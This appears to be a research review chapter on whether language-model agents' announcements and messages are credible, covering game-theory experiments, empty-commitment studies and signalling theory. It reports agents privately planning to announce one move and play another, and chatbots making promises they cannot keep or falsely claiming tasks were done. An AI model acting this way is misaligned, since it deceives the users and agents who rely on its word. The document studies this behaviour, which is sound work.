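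Reputation can make an announcement believable only if listeners remember what the speaker did and the speaker's later payoffs depend on it. An agent whose memory resets after each task cannot punish a broken announcement unless somebody keeps a record for it. Others can still hold a record against a speaker whose memory resets, but the speaker has no reason to protect a record that its prompt doesn't mention. If copies are interchangeable, an operator can also retire one with a bad record and start another under a new name. Copies with the same weights and prompt should behave alike, so one copy's record is evidence about the rest. But a copy that aims only to maximise its own payoff gains from breaking its word, even though listeners then trust the other copies less.

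### Announcements that the experimenters assigned

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine language models in six one-shot games, with groups of three to five. Each prompt contained the rules, the move the model had "publicly announced" and the other players' announcements, and asked for the model's actual move. The team wrote all the announcements and covered every strategically different combination. They asked each model five times and took the most common answer.

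| Game | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | Enjoyment of 5 or 10, minus an equal share of the bill (2 per cheap dish, 8 per expensive one) |
| Public Goods | Give 0 to 5 tokens | Tokens kept, plus an equal share of 1.5 times all tokens given |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish | Own catch, or 0 for everyone if the total exceeds three per agent |
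| Weakest Link | Effort from 0 to 5 | 3 times the group's lowest effort, minus 2 times own effort |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not | 0 for volunteers; for others, 1 if somebody volunteers and −5 if nobody does |
| El Farol Bar | Go or stay home | 0 at home; at the bar, 10 if fewer than half go and −5 otherwise |

On average, the models broke 56.6% of their announcements. Qwen3-30B had the lowest rate, 29%, and Gemini 3 Flash the highest, 68%. Group size had almost no effect on the rate.

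The team sorted the breaks by who would gain if everyone else did what they had announced. The last column of the next table shows how often a model made each kind of break when the game allowed it.

| Kind of break | Effect on the agent | Effect on the group | How often models made it when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | Does not lose | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Loses | 38.4% |
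| Altruistic | Does not gain | Gains | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not gain | Does not gain | 19.3% |

In one of the win-win cases, three agents share a lake. The model has announced a catch of two fish, and the other two agents have announced four each. The total of ten is one more than the lake can support, so everyone would get nothing. If the model breaks its word and catches only one fish, it earns 1 and the lake survives, which leaves every agent better off. Selfish breaks were common mainly in the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, where every profitable break leaves the group worse off.

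A model that ignored its own assigned announcement would match it half the time in the three games with two moves and one time in six in the three games with six moves. Its average break rate would be 66.7%, which is exactly GPT-5-mini's rate in all three group sizes. A payoff-maximising player that believed the others would also ignore its own announcement, because its past words don't change which move has the highest payoff. The overall average of 56.6% is below this baseline, so announcements influenced the models somewhat, though not much. They had the most influence on Qwen3-30B, which never departed from its announced contribution in Public Goods.

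### Did the models register that they were breaking their word?

The models gave a brief explanation with each move. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 grade these explanations in 20,428 cases where a model did not make the move it had announced. Of these explanations, 50% did not mention the announcement, and another 4% mentioned it without acknowledging any change. About 30% acknowledged the change in neutral terms such as "reconsidering". The remaining 16% openly described breaking a promise or contained strategic reasoning about the announcement.

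The team concludes that most models break promises without stated awareness, but this depends on counting neutral acknowledgements as low awareness. In five of the nine models, more than half of the explanations acknowledged the change from the announced move in some way. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lower the overall figure because more than 80% of their explanations didn't mention the announcement. GPT-5-mini's moves also look like those of a model that gave the announcement no weight. However, the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model could have considered the announcement without mentioning it. Some recorded breaks may also be errors. In one printed example, the recorded move was to catch five fish, but the explanation gave reasons for keeping a promise to catch none.

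A more basic objection is that the models never made these promises. Many of the assigned announcements were ones no sensible player would choose, such as the plan to take two fish, which would have emptied the lake. A model might also treat an announcement in its prompt as part of a puzzle rather than as a commitment. The team assigned the announcements so that every model would have the same incentives to break them, and argued that models that break assigned commitments would probably break their own too. But a model that chooses its own announcement can pick one it has no incentive to break, so the rate of broken promises could equally well fall.

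### Announcements that the models chose

In the companion study *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds, with 20 trials for each combination of game and group. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan. The agents then announced their moves one at a time, each seeing the earlier announcements, before choosing what to play. Afterwards they saw everyone's announcements, moves and payoffs. Each agent rated its trust in the others from 1 to 5 and wrote a short assessment of them, which went into its next planning prompt.

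The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran on the same model. The figures in brackets are the share of those breaks in which the agent's private plan already differed from its announcement.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| Public Goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
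| Tragedy of the Commons | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Weakest Link | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |

Averaged over the 18 combinations, agents broke 70% of their own announcements in the first round, when they had no record to go on, and 44% in the last. Choosing their own words therefore did not make the models more faithful at first, which supports the team's expectation. The comparison with the assigned announcements is loose, because the models were different and the planning prompt had separate questions for what the agent would do and what it would say, which hints that the two could differ.

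Break rates ranged from 0% to 98.6%. The paper says that one model covered this whole range, but none did. Llama came closest, with 10% in the Tragedy of the Commons and 98.6% in El Farol. The differences between games partly fit the two tests. Break rates were lowest on average in Weakest Link, where an agent that plans an effort of 2 gains nothing if the others put in 5, so it has no reason to overstate its own effort. They were highest in the Diner's Dilemma, where "I'll order cheap" is not self-committing because switching to the expensive dish adds 5 in enjoyment and only 1.20 to the agent's share of the bill.

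The tests can mislead when several agents speak, as in the Volunteer's Dilemma. "I will volunteer" passes both tests if only one agent says it, because the others will then leave the job to that agent and it would lose 5 by backing out. Once a second agent has said the same, each can back out and rely on the other. In the first round, 60% of the Claude agents and 98% of the Llama agents broke their announcements. Every agent in those groups scored −5, which means none of them volunteered.

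### Planned and unplanned breaks

In the conditions where agents broke the most announcements, they had privately planned nearly all of the breaks. An agent would write in its private plan that it intended to announce the cheap dish and order the expensive one, and then do so. In the games with six moves, the paper's formula also counts a break as planned if the final move matched neither the plan nor the announcement, so some of the figures for those games may be too high.

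GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma is the clearest exception, with only 4% of its breaks planned. It usually announced the move it intended to make, then changed it after hearing the others. Llama in the Tragedy of the Commons and GPT-5.2 in El Farol were similar, with about 30% of their breaks planned. In these games the best move depends on what the others say, so a late change may be a sensible response rather than a deception. It still makes the announcement less useful to anyone who relied on it.

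Shi and colleagues caution that the agents' plans may not reflect the process that produced their moves. But in the Diner's Dilemma the plans predict the moves well, which matters for an overseer who can read the plans.

### What changed over ten rounds

Some groups became more honest without becoming more cooperative. In the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, every Claude agent broke its announcement, but the rate of broken announcements fell to 6% in the second round and stayed below 30%. The payoffs show that these agents ordered the expensive dish almost every time throughout the game, so they became more honest only because they stopped announcing the cheap one. Average trust rose from 1.00 to 2.92, although no agent was better off.

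In Public Goods, GPT-5.2 and Claude agents both broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and fewer than one in ten in the last. If each agent gives c tokens on average, the average payoff is 5 + 0.5c. GPT-5.2 ended at 5.03, which implies that its agents gave almost nothing, and because they broke few announcements, they must usually have said they would. Claude ended at 6.07, which implies that its agents gave about two tokens each. Both models' announcements became reliable, but only Claude's agents had anything like an agreement to cooperate.

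Other groups learned little. Llama's break rate in Public Goods stayed between 83% and 91%. GPT-5.2 announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one in at least 90% of cases in every round, although the agents' trust in one another averaged only 1.17. Announcements that everyone ignores don't affect payoffs, so the agents had no incentive to stop making false ones. These announcements were babbling, though they sounded like promises. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's break rate rose from 10% to about a third. Letting agents learn from the record therefore does not reliably make their announcements credible.

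### Groups of different models

Shi and colleagues also placed one or two agents in a group that ran on another model. A single Llama agent did badly in the Diner's Dilemma. When it spoke first, it averaged 0.82 among four GPT-5.2 agents, which averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. It did even worse when it spoke last and could see all the other announcements. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through the tenth.

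The team's explanation is that the models interpret announcements in incompatible ways. Llama acts as though other agents' announcements were binding, so it orders the cheap dish when they promise to, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk. Mixed groups of GPT-5.2 and Claude had no gap, because every agent ordered the expensive dish. By the fourth round, they also truthfully announced that they would order it.

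A tendency by Llama to order the cheap dish, whatever the others announce, would explain the payoffs just as well and more simply. All five agents pay the same share of the bill, so within a round an expensive dish is always worth 5 more than a cheap one. The payoff gaps therefore imply that Llama ordered the expensive dish about 31 percentage points less often than GPT-5.2 and 52 points less often than Claude. In all-Llama groups, Llama ordered the cheap dish almost every time, even though the other agents kept announcing the expensive one. A model with that habit would earn less than GPT-5.2 and Claude whether or not anybody spoke. A version without announcements would separate the two explanations, but the study did not include one.

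Other results count against the idea that Llama treats announcements as binding. In all-Llama groups, it broke 98% of its announcements. When one Llama agent was grouped with Claude agents and spoke first, Llama's moves were consistent with the Claude agents' announcements 55% of the time, while the Claude agents' moves were consistent with Llama's announcements 80% of the time. Two Llama agents grouped with three GPT-5.2 agents reportedly averaged 4.38, which was 2.85 more than their partners. These figures would require GPT-5.2 to have ordered the cheap dish about nine times in ten, although it never did so in all-GPT-5.2 groups. The paper's labels for the two models may be swapped in this condition.

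The paper describes the gaps in El Farol as small, but its full results include some of the largest gaps in the study. A lone Claude agent that spoke first among four Llama agents averaged 7.40, while the Llama agents averaged 0.04. The Llama agents nearly always announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed at home. An agent that believed them would have stayed at home too. Whatever the cause of each gap, an operator cannot predict how well a model will do in a mixed group by testing it only with copies of itself.

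### Why a break rate does not measure information

A break rate gives the share of moves that differ from the announcement. A listener needs to know something else, which is how far the announcement helps to predict the move. Take an agent that plays 100 rounds and always does the opposite of what it says:

| | Cooperates | Defects |
|---|---|---|
| Announces "cooperate" | 0 | 50 |
| Announces "defect" | 50 | 0 |

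Its break rate is 100%, but each announcement delivers a full bit of information to a listener who knows the pattern. A second agent always makes the same announcement:

| | Cooperates | Defects |
|---|---|---|
| Announces "cooperate" | 90 | 10 |
| Announces "defect" | 0 | 0 |

The agent's break rate is only 10%, but its announcements carry no information. A listener who knows its record already expects it to cooperate with 90% probability, and hearing the announcement doesn't change that estimate.

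Many of the results in *When Agents Lie* resemble the second agent. Claude never broke an announcement in Weakest Link. Its agents earned the maximum of 5 in every round, so all of them must have announced and made the maximum effort every time. In the Diner's Dilemma, the break rates for GPT-5.2, Claude and Llama were 97%, 27% and 98%. But each model ordered the same dish at least 99% of the time when grouped only with copies of itself, so its announcements carried close to zero bits of information about its order, whether the break rate was 27% or 98%.

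In the other games the moves varied, so the announcements could have been informative even where agents often broke them. Testing this would require counts of how often each announcement preceded each move. Shi and colleagues report the break rates but not those counts.

Human players can also nearly all announce the same move. In Charness's Stag Hunt, 95% of senders announced the stag move, and 91% of all senders then made it. His counts imply that an announcement carried only about 0.09 bits of information about the sender's move. Still, players with messages reached the better outcome at least four times as often as players without them, an effect discussed in the next section.

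### Promises that an agent cannot keep

Farrell's and Aumann's tests are about what the speaker will want to do and assume that it will be able to do it, but a language model may be unable to. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, give the example of a chatbot that promises to remind a user the next day, although it will not run again until the user writes. They call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or runtime could carry it out.

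Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters received 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks and similar services. With no tools and no information about the runtime, the models made an empty promise in 37% of replies and falsely claimed to have done the job in another 9%. The combined rate ranged from about 35% for Qwen3.5 9B to 60% for Ministral 3 14B. GPT-6.1 Sol, a far stronger model, did one or the other in 4% of replies and otherwise mostly told the user what it could not do.

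The headline rate for the open models depends on the choice of requests and on the automated checker. With results from a customer-support version of the prompt included, the failure rate was 26% for requests adapted from real voice-assistant commands and 52% for requests the team wrote from templates. The checker, which ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, flagged some replies that human annotators accepted. After correcting for this, the team puts the rate for the open models at 31.5% or higher. GPT-6.1 Sol's low rate is less certain because it was grading its own replies.

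Even when an agent has the tool it needs to keep a promise, it can fail to use it. With a scheduler available, the open models did not make the necessary tool call for about 8% of their feasible promises. Stating in the prompt what the runtime could do cut failures from 46% to 25% when the models had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. A firmer instruction to schedule every later action or decline it reduced failures with a scheduler by about 4 percentage points, but also made the models refuse 9 percentage points more of the requests they could have served. The most effective remedy was to check each finished reply and have the model rewrite any that failed. The rewrite removed the false promise but did not set the reminder.

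The same problem arises between agents when one promises to report back after a job finishes, or promises that a third agent will do something. Tang and colleagues count a promise about a third agent as empty unless the speaker has some means of delegating, because one agent cannot directly commit another. A listener with access to the speaker's tools and runtime settings can detect an empty promise as soon as it is made, whereas it can detect a broken promise like those in the two studies by Shi and colleagues only when the agent moves.

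## Can messages change behaviour without carrying information?

Letting agents talk can change how they play even when the messages carry no information. In Charness's Stag Hunt, messages helped pairs reach the better outcome although nearly all senders announced the same move. Receivers may have needed only to know that the sender could make that announcement, because they could work out before reading it that a sender who expected to be believed would hunt stag.

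A message to a language model adds text to its prompt, and added text can change the model's choice whatever its content. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents saw lists of ten numbers before playing simple games. In some runs the agents wrote the numbers, and in others a random-number generator produced them. Two Mistral Large agents instructed to be cooperative cooperated in 59% of their Prisoner's Dilemma moves after seeing random numbers, compared with 95% in the other conditions. The random numbers contained no information about either agent, and which numbers came up did not seem to matter. Across four models, none of 53 one-shot tests showed that a receiver's move depended on them.

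### Signalling and listening

Researchers who train agents to invent their own codes divide communication into two behaviours. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) define positive signalling as a statistical dependence between an agent's messages and what it observes or does. They define positive listening as the receiver acting differently after some message than it would after a blank one. Positive listening is easy to achieve, and the random numbers that changed Mistral's behaviour would qualify. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) also calls it a relatively weak demand.

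A common test for signalling is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next move. The same measure, applied to the sender's message and the receiver's move, can miss listening. Suppose a sender truthfully announces X or Y, and the receiver should match it in half the games and do the opposite in the rest. Across all the games, a receiver that responds perfectly plays X half the time after each message, so the measured information is zero. Lowe and colleagues instead hold the game fixed, change only the message and measure how the probabilities of the receiver's moves change, which they call the causal influence of communication.

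Their experiment shows why both tests are necessary. Two small neural networks learned to play games whose payoffs changed every round. Before moving, each sent the other a message that had no direct effect on the payoffs. In games with four moves per player, a message carried 0.74 bits of information about its sender's next move, but in 98% of those games, changing the message had almost no effect on the other agent. The team then trained new agents, replacing each message with a random one before it reached the other agent. The original messages still carried 0.70 bits about their senders' moves.

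The correlation arose because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its message and its move. When the team gave the two tasks separate networks, the figure fell to 0.18 bits. The messages were also redundant, because the payoffs alone predicted the other agent's move about as well. A language model also uses one network to write its messages and choose its moves, so a match between message and move doesn't necessarily mean that the message serves any purpose.

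Deleting the messages from a trained system is an unreliable test of listening. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks can fail on unfamiliar input, so performance may drop even if the messages were useless. They recommend training one system with messages and another without. That is rarely practical for an off-the-shelf language model, but an experimenter can instead replace each message with another of the same kind.

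When agents wrote the numbers as messages in Buscemi and colleagues' one-shot games, the receiver's move depended on them in 21 of 60 tests, compared with about three expected by chance. This is better evidence of listening, but it is not conclusive, because the second agent read the first agent's numbers before writing its own, which could therefore reflect a plan the first agent had already formed. Some messages that looked meaningful revealed little about the sender's plan. In the Stag Hunt, cooperative GPT-4o agents often sent a row of fours, the payoff when both hunt stag, and received a row of threes. In 18 such exchanges, they went on to hunt stag nine times and hare nine times.

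### Small models that stop alternating

Two studies from Northeastern University found that short messages make small language models steadier. In the earlier study, *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lorè and Heydari (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma under six framings, such as business rivals or friends. They measured how far the average cooperation rate strayed from a smooth curve over the rounds. One-sentence messages reduced this deviation significantly in 17 of 24 combinations of model and framing.

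Rewording the instructions could have a similar effect to adding messages. Under the business framing, Qwen 2.5 7B had a roughness of 0.41 without messages and almost zero with them. A reworded prompt without messages reduced it to 0.13, about 70% of the reduction that messages produced. The effect of rewording was smaller in the neutral framing and inconsistent across models.

Lorè and Heydari also limited agents to one word per message and still found significant reductions in 13 of 24 combinations. One word is enough to name one of two moves, so this result doesn't show that content is unimportant.

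An average can hide what individual agents do. If half of them cooperate only in odd rounds and the other half only in even rounds, the average stays at 50% although every agent changes its move each round. The follow-up in September 2026, *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* by Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, therefore counts how often each agent changes its move from one round to the next. It covers 19,200 pairs playing four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Snowdrift (where each player would rather the other did the work, but both lose most if neither does) and Harmony (where cooperating is always best). The four open-weight models, from the Gemma, Granite, Falcon and Qwen families, had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

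Agents switched moves 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. Play was significantly steadier with messages in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, and less steady in five. Agents with messages also cooperated more and earned more, as they would if they had reached an understanding.

Without messages, however, Qwen switched moves 94% of the time and Granite 92%, because most of their agents alternated between the two moves. An agent that cooperates with probability p, independently each round, switches 2p(1 − p) of the time, which is never more than half. In 591 of 600 Qwen pairs playing Harmony, both agents alternated for all ten rounds, although one move was always better. The team notes that a tendency to avoid repeating the last letter written would produce this pattern. The moves were always called A and B, in that order, and the team did not test other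 labels. Gemma and Falcon switched only 32% and 37% of the time without messages, and messages reduced these rates by 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points.

The two conditions also differed in their instructions. Agents that could talk had several extra paragraphs telling them to use messages to raise their scores, to read their counterpart's messages critically, and not to disclose their moves or strategy. The study does not measure whether the messages predicted the sender's move, so it does not test for positive signalling.

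### What the controls show about content

The follow-up study includes three further experiments on why the agents became steadier. In the first, the team took 38,400 decisions from games with messages and asked the model for each decision again after changing only the latest message. If p and r are the probabilities of choosing A in two successive rounds, the chance of a switch is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = (r − p)² + p(1 − p) + r(1 − r).

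The squared term measures drift, a change in the model's preference between rounds. The rest comes from uncertainty within each round. A model that chooses A with probability 0.9 in both rounds has an 18% chance of switching, all of it from uncertainty. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the chance is 82%, and drift accounts for 64 of those percentage points.

The table shows by how many percentage points each text lowered the chance of a switch, compared with no current message. A negative number means the text made a switch more likely. The unrelated text was four plain facts, such as that the sky is blue.

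| Text before the decision | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Agent's own message, labelled as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Partner's message, labelled as the agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Unrelated text, labelled as unrelated | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text, labelled as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

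Unrelated text steadied Qwen more than half as much as a real message did, and it steadied Falcon slightly more. In Qwen, the unrelated text worked almost entirely by reducing uncertainty, while real messages also reduced drift by 4.2 points.

Content mattered when the label was the same. In all four models, agents switched less after real messages labelled as the partner's than after unrelated text with the same label. The difference was 21 points in Qwen and 5 to 10 in the others. Part of this gap arises because unrelated text made agents less steady than no message did, perhaps because an off-topic remark from a partner, such as one about the colour of the sky, is confusing. In Gemma and Granite, real messages did not reduce switching compared with no message.

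When the labels were swapped, Qwen's own message, presented as its partner's, steadied it as much as the partner's real message did. This is evidence against the idea that Qwen was learning something from its partner. The effect apparently required a plausible message under the partner's name, but what this partner had written made little difference. However, the two messages may often have been similar, since both agents ran on the same model and had played the same game, so a message from a different pair would have been a stronger control.

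Granite switched 73.5 points less often in games with messages, but removing the current message from a decision hardly changed its chance of switching. The team suggests that earlier messages, the agent's own writing or the accumulated history may explain the difference. The longer instructions could also explain it, because they stayed in the prompt throughout this test. The replayed games had already settled down, so there was less switching left to remove.

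In the second experiment, the team wrote one message promising to pursue mutual benefit and another promising to pursue the sender's own highest score. They paired each with a record showing that the partner had just played A or B. In Gemma, the selfish message raised expected switching by 12 points relative to the cooperative one if the partner had played A, and lowered it by 24 points if the partner had played B. Falcon and Granite also reacted strongly to the combination of message and record, while Qwen reacted only slightly. Because the messages had the same format and label, this is good evidence that the models respond to a message's content and interpret it in light of recent play. But the experimenters wrote the messages, so the results show only how models respond to messages, not whether the messages they write are informative. The experiment also measured steadiness, which doesn't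 show whether the receiver chose a better reply.

The third experiment changed the models' internal states. At a given layer, a model represents its input as a list of numbers, or a point in space. The team averaged these points separately after cooperative and selfish messages, and took the direction from one average to the other. Then, in new Prisoner's Dilemma games with messages, they removed each state's component along that direction whenever the agent chose a move. At layer 22 of 28, this raised Qwen's switching from 6% to 70%. Falcon's rose by 58 percentage points at layer 20. Qwen went back to alternating and remained confident in each choice.

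Steady play therefore depends on something in that part of the model. But the team did not remove a random direction for comparison, so it is unclear how specific the effect is. The cooperative and selfish messages also favour different moves, so the direction may represent a preference for A over B that steady play requires even without messages. Removing the same direction in games without messages would help to separate these explanations.

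### Corrupted reports in a group Stag Hunt

If agents rely on one another's reports, tampering with the reports should change their play. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 8B, in a Stag Hunt for groups of up to five. In the main setting, the hunt succeeded if at least three of five agents hunted stag. A stag hunter got 4 if the hunt succeeded and 0 if it failed, while a hare hunter got 2 either way. Agents acted in a fixed order for up to four rounds, and each could read the earlier agents' moves and one-sentence reasons.

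A program secretly reversed some agents' moves. If a corrupted agent chose stag, the public record showed hare, with a new reason written to match, and hare also counted as its move.

Hunts succeeded 97% of the time with one corrupted agent, but only 12% of the time with four. Most of this fall came directly from reversing the corrupted agents' choices. If all five agents choose stag, two reversals still leave the three hunters needed, but a third makes the hunt fail even though no agent chose differently. Judged by the agents' original choices, success fell only from 97% to 78%. The honest agents chose stag less often as corruption increased, but their cooperation didn't collapse at any particular number of corrupted agents. Every group of five had at least one corrupted agent, so there was no uncorrupted group to show whether the first one changed anything.

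Honest agents seemed to follow the reports. In a fitted model, they were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag if all the earlier reports were for stag than if none were. To test whether the agents tracked who was reliable, Liu and colleagues compared 2,852 choices with three rules. A rule that gave equal weight to the current round's reports matched 82.9% of choices. Carrying over the average from earlier rounds raised this to 84.6%, and weighting each speaker by its record raised it only to 85.0%. The agents therefore gave little sign of learning to ignore particular speakers.

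The agents had no good reason to ignore the reports, though, because every public report correctly stated the move that would count, even if the agent had originally chosen the other one. In the third rule, the speaker's record measured how often its reports of stag or hare agreed with the group's success or failure, rather than how often they were honest. An agent that accurately reported hare during a successful hunt therefore lost credit. Testing whether models learn to ignore false reports would require changing the public record while letting the original moves count, which the team leaves to future work.

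### What would show that agents exchanged information

Showing that agents exchanged information requires evidence about both the sender and the receiver. The following comparisons would fill the gaps in these studies.

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Each message with the sender's private fact or next move | Whether the message adds to what the receiver already knows |
| Identical instructions, with and without a delivered message | Whether the instructions alone change play |
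| The real message with one from another game, in the same format | Whether the receiver uses the content of this exchange |
| The same game with a different private fact for the sender | Whether the receiver's move follows the fact |
| The sender's message with one the receiver writes for itself | Whether a second agent contributes anything |

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) reports evidence of messages that do carry information. Instead of text, its agents exchange lists of numbers taken from inside the models. On one task, the receiver's accuracy was 8.6% without a message, 72.9% with the right message and 9.3% with a message from another example. When the team changed the sender's fact, the receiver picked the new correct answer 72.9% of the time.

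Almost any change to a prompt changes some answers, so messages from other examples are an important control. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) calculated how many more questions a receiver could get right if somebody always picked the better of its answers with and without a message. Giving it a message about another question, or just reordering the answer options, created about as much potential gain as real messages. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) adds a comparison with a message the receiver generates itself, since useful content need not come from a second agent.

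A receiver that moves towards the sender's answer may also be responding to how much the sender wrote. In *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026), a Qwen3 4B receiver saw another agent's answer to a medical question, either alone or with the agent's full reasoning. Adding the reasoning raised how often the receiver adopted a correct answer from 39% to 80%, but it also raised how often it adopted a wrong one from 20% to 58%, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

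Results from models of 7 to 9 billion parameters are a poor guide to how much messages will change a frontier model's play. The 45-point fall in switching came mostly from two models that alternated almost constantly without messages, and messages can reduce switching much less in a model that doesn't. The Northeastern studies also excluded models trained to reason before answering. In the corrupted Stag Hunt, the rule that weighted speakers by their record matched 96% of GPT-5.2's choices but only 62% of Llama 3.1 8B's, so the two models responded quite differently to the same reports.

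Larger models can still react to a channel in unexpected ways, as Mistral Large did to random numbers, and the direction of the effect varies. In Buscemi and colleagues' one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, ordinary messages raised cooperation between two selfish GPT-4o agents from 0% to 14%. Selfish DeepSeek-V3 agents cooperated 33% of the time with ordinary messages and 74% in the other conditions. Researchers therefore have to repeat the controls on each new model. They can do this without access to the weights, except for changes to internal states, by editing the prompt and sampling the model's moves many times.

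## When does a cost make a message credible, and what is costly for a language model?

A message that costs something to send can be easier to believe than a free one, but the cost alone is not enough. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence worked out what else is needed, using education as his example. Employers could sensibly pay graduates more, even if a degree taught nothing useful, as long as able people found it easier to earn one.

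### Who finds the signal expensive

Suppose a strong worker is worth 2 to an employer and a weak worker is worth 1. Employers cannot tell them apart, so they pay each worker what they expect that worker to be worth. Workers can buy a signal of size e, such as years of study, which costs a weak worker e and a strong worker e/2. If employers pay 2 to anyone with the signal and 1 to everyone else, the signal raises a worker's wage by 1. A weak worker will not buy it if e is at least 1, and a strong worker will buy it if e is at most 2, so any size from 1 to 2 separates them.

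| Size of signal | Weak worker's wage minus cost | Strong worker's wage minus cost | Who prefers it to a wage of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | Both |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Only the strong worker |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | Neither |

Separation is only one possible outcome. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) notes that, in a version with one fixed signal, an equilibrium without separation also exists under the same conditions. If employers ignore the signal, workers have no reason to buy it. With equal numbers of strong and weak workers, everyone then earns 1.5, which is more than either kind keeps when the strong buy a signal of size 1.5.

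Economists call Spence's requirement the single-crossing condition. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the condition as requiring that higher messages cost higher types less than they cost lower types. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) analyses a game in which every type of sender wants the receiver to cooperate. Free messages convey no information in this game, but an arbitrarily small difference in cost between the types makes messages somewhat informative.

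A cost that is the same for every sender makes a message credible only if some senders gain more than others from being believed. Both kinds of worker in the example gain 1, so both will pay a price below 1 and neither will pay a price above 1. Suppose instead that several agents are queuing for a shared computer, and each says its task is urgent. If going first is worth 5 credits to an agent with an urgent task and 2 credits to one with a routine task, only agents with urgent tasks will pay a fee between 2 and 5, so the fee makes the claim believable. But a fraudster may gain more from being believed than an honest seller does, and then a fee drives out the honest seller first.

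### What language models did to written applications

Careful writing used to work partly as a signal of this kind, because a tailored letter took time to write, and took less time for someone who understood the job. A language model now produces fluent, detailed text in seconds for almost nothing.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured what this did to job applications on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. Their sample covers about 61,000 posts and 2.7 million applications for coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They measured effort as the time from a worker's first click on a job post to the submission of the proposal. They had Llama 4 Maverick judge each proposal on nine criteria, such as whether the worker had read the post and understood the task, for a total score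 of 0 to 18. Tailoring to the job counted double, and a near-copy of another proposal by the same worker got no credit for tailoring.

Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the scores largely met the requirements of Spence's model. Workers scored higher on the proposals they spent longer on. Among those who got the job, the ones who had spent longer were more likely to finish it with a five-star rating. Employers were willing to pay for tailoring, but not measurably for general qualities such as clear English and a professional tone.

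| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on a proposal | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Average score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 2.96 | 4.63 |
| Cut in the asking price worth as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |

The drop in the last row understates the change, because scores were more spread out after ChatGPT and a standard deviation therefore covered more points. Galdin and Silbert's estimates imply that one point was worth about $9 before ChatGPT and about $3 afterwards. The wider spread also shows that the proposals had not all become alike, but a high score no longer indicated effort. Proposals written with the platform's own AI tool scored 11.88 on average, and those that took more time tended to score lower. Scores also stopped predicting five-star ratings, although the time spent still predicted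 them.

This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the market may have contributed. But the timing points to language models, because the score's influence on hiring began to fall after ChatGPT's release and fell further after the platform introduced its tool in April 2023.

Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on who gets hired by fitting a model to the earlier market and simulating it without any written signal. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they did worse when only price distinguished the applicants. Reputation and other visible characteristics could not replace the proposals because they explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Average wages fell by 5%, which roughly made up for employers' loss from hiring less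 able workers. The simulation describes an extreme case, since real employers still gave the scores some weight in 2024.

Cover letters show a similar pattern. *Labor market signals* (2026) finds that language models improve weaker applicants' letters the most and make letters less informative. The better letters did not bring more interviews, because the improvements were mainly in standard passages that matter less to recruiters. But in the model in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026), giving applicants access to generative AI can either increase or decrease an evaluator's mistakes. Mistakes should decrease if able applicants get more out of the tool than weak ones do.

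### Cheaper signals and narrower gaps

A signal can still separate strong workers from weak ones after its cost falls. If a tool cut both workers' costs in Spence's example to a tenth, any signal between 10 and 20 would separate them, and the strong worker's total cost need not rise. Separation fails if the signal cannot go high enough, which can happen when it has a maximum, such as a proposal score capped at 18. Separation also becomes harder if the tool reduces costs more for weak workers than for strong ones.

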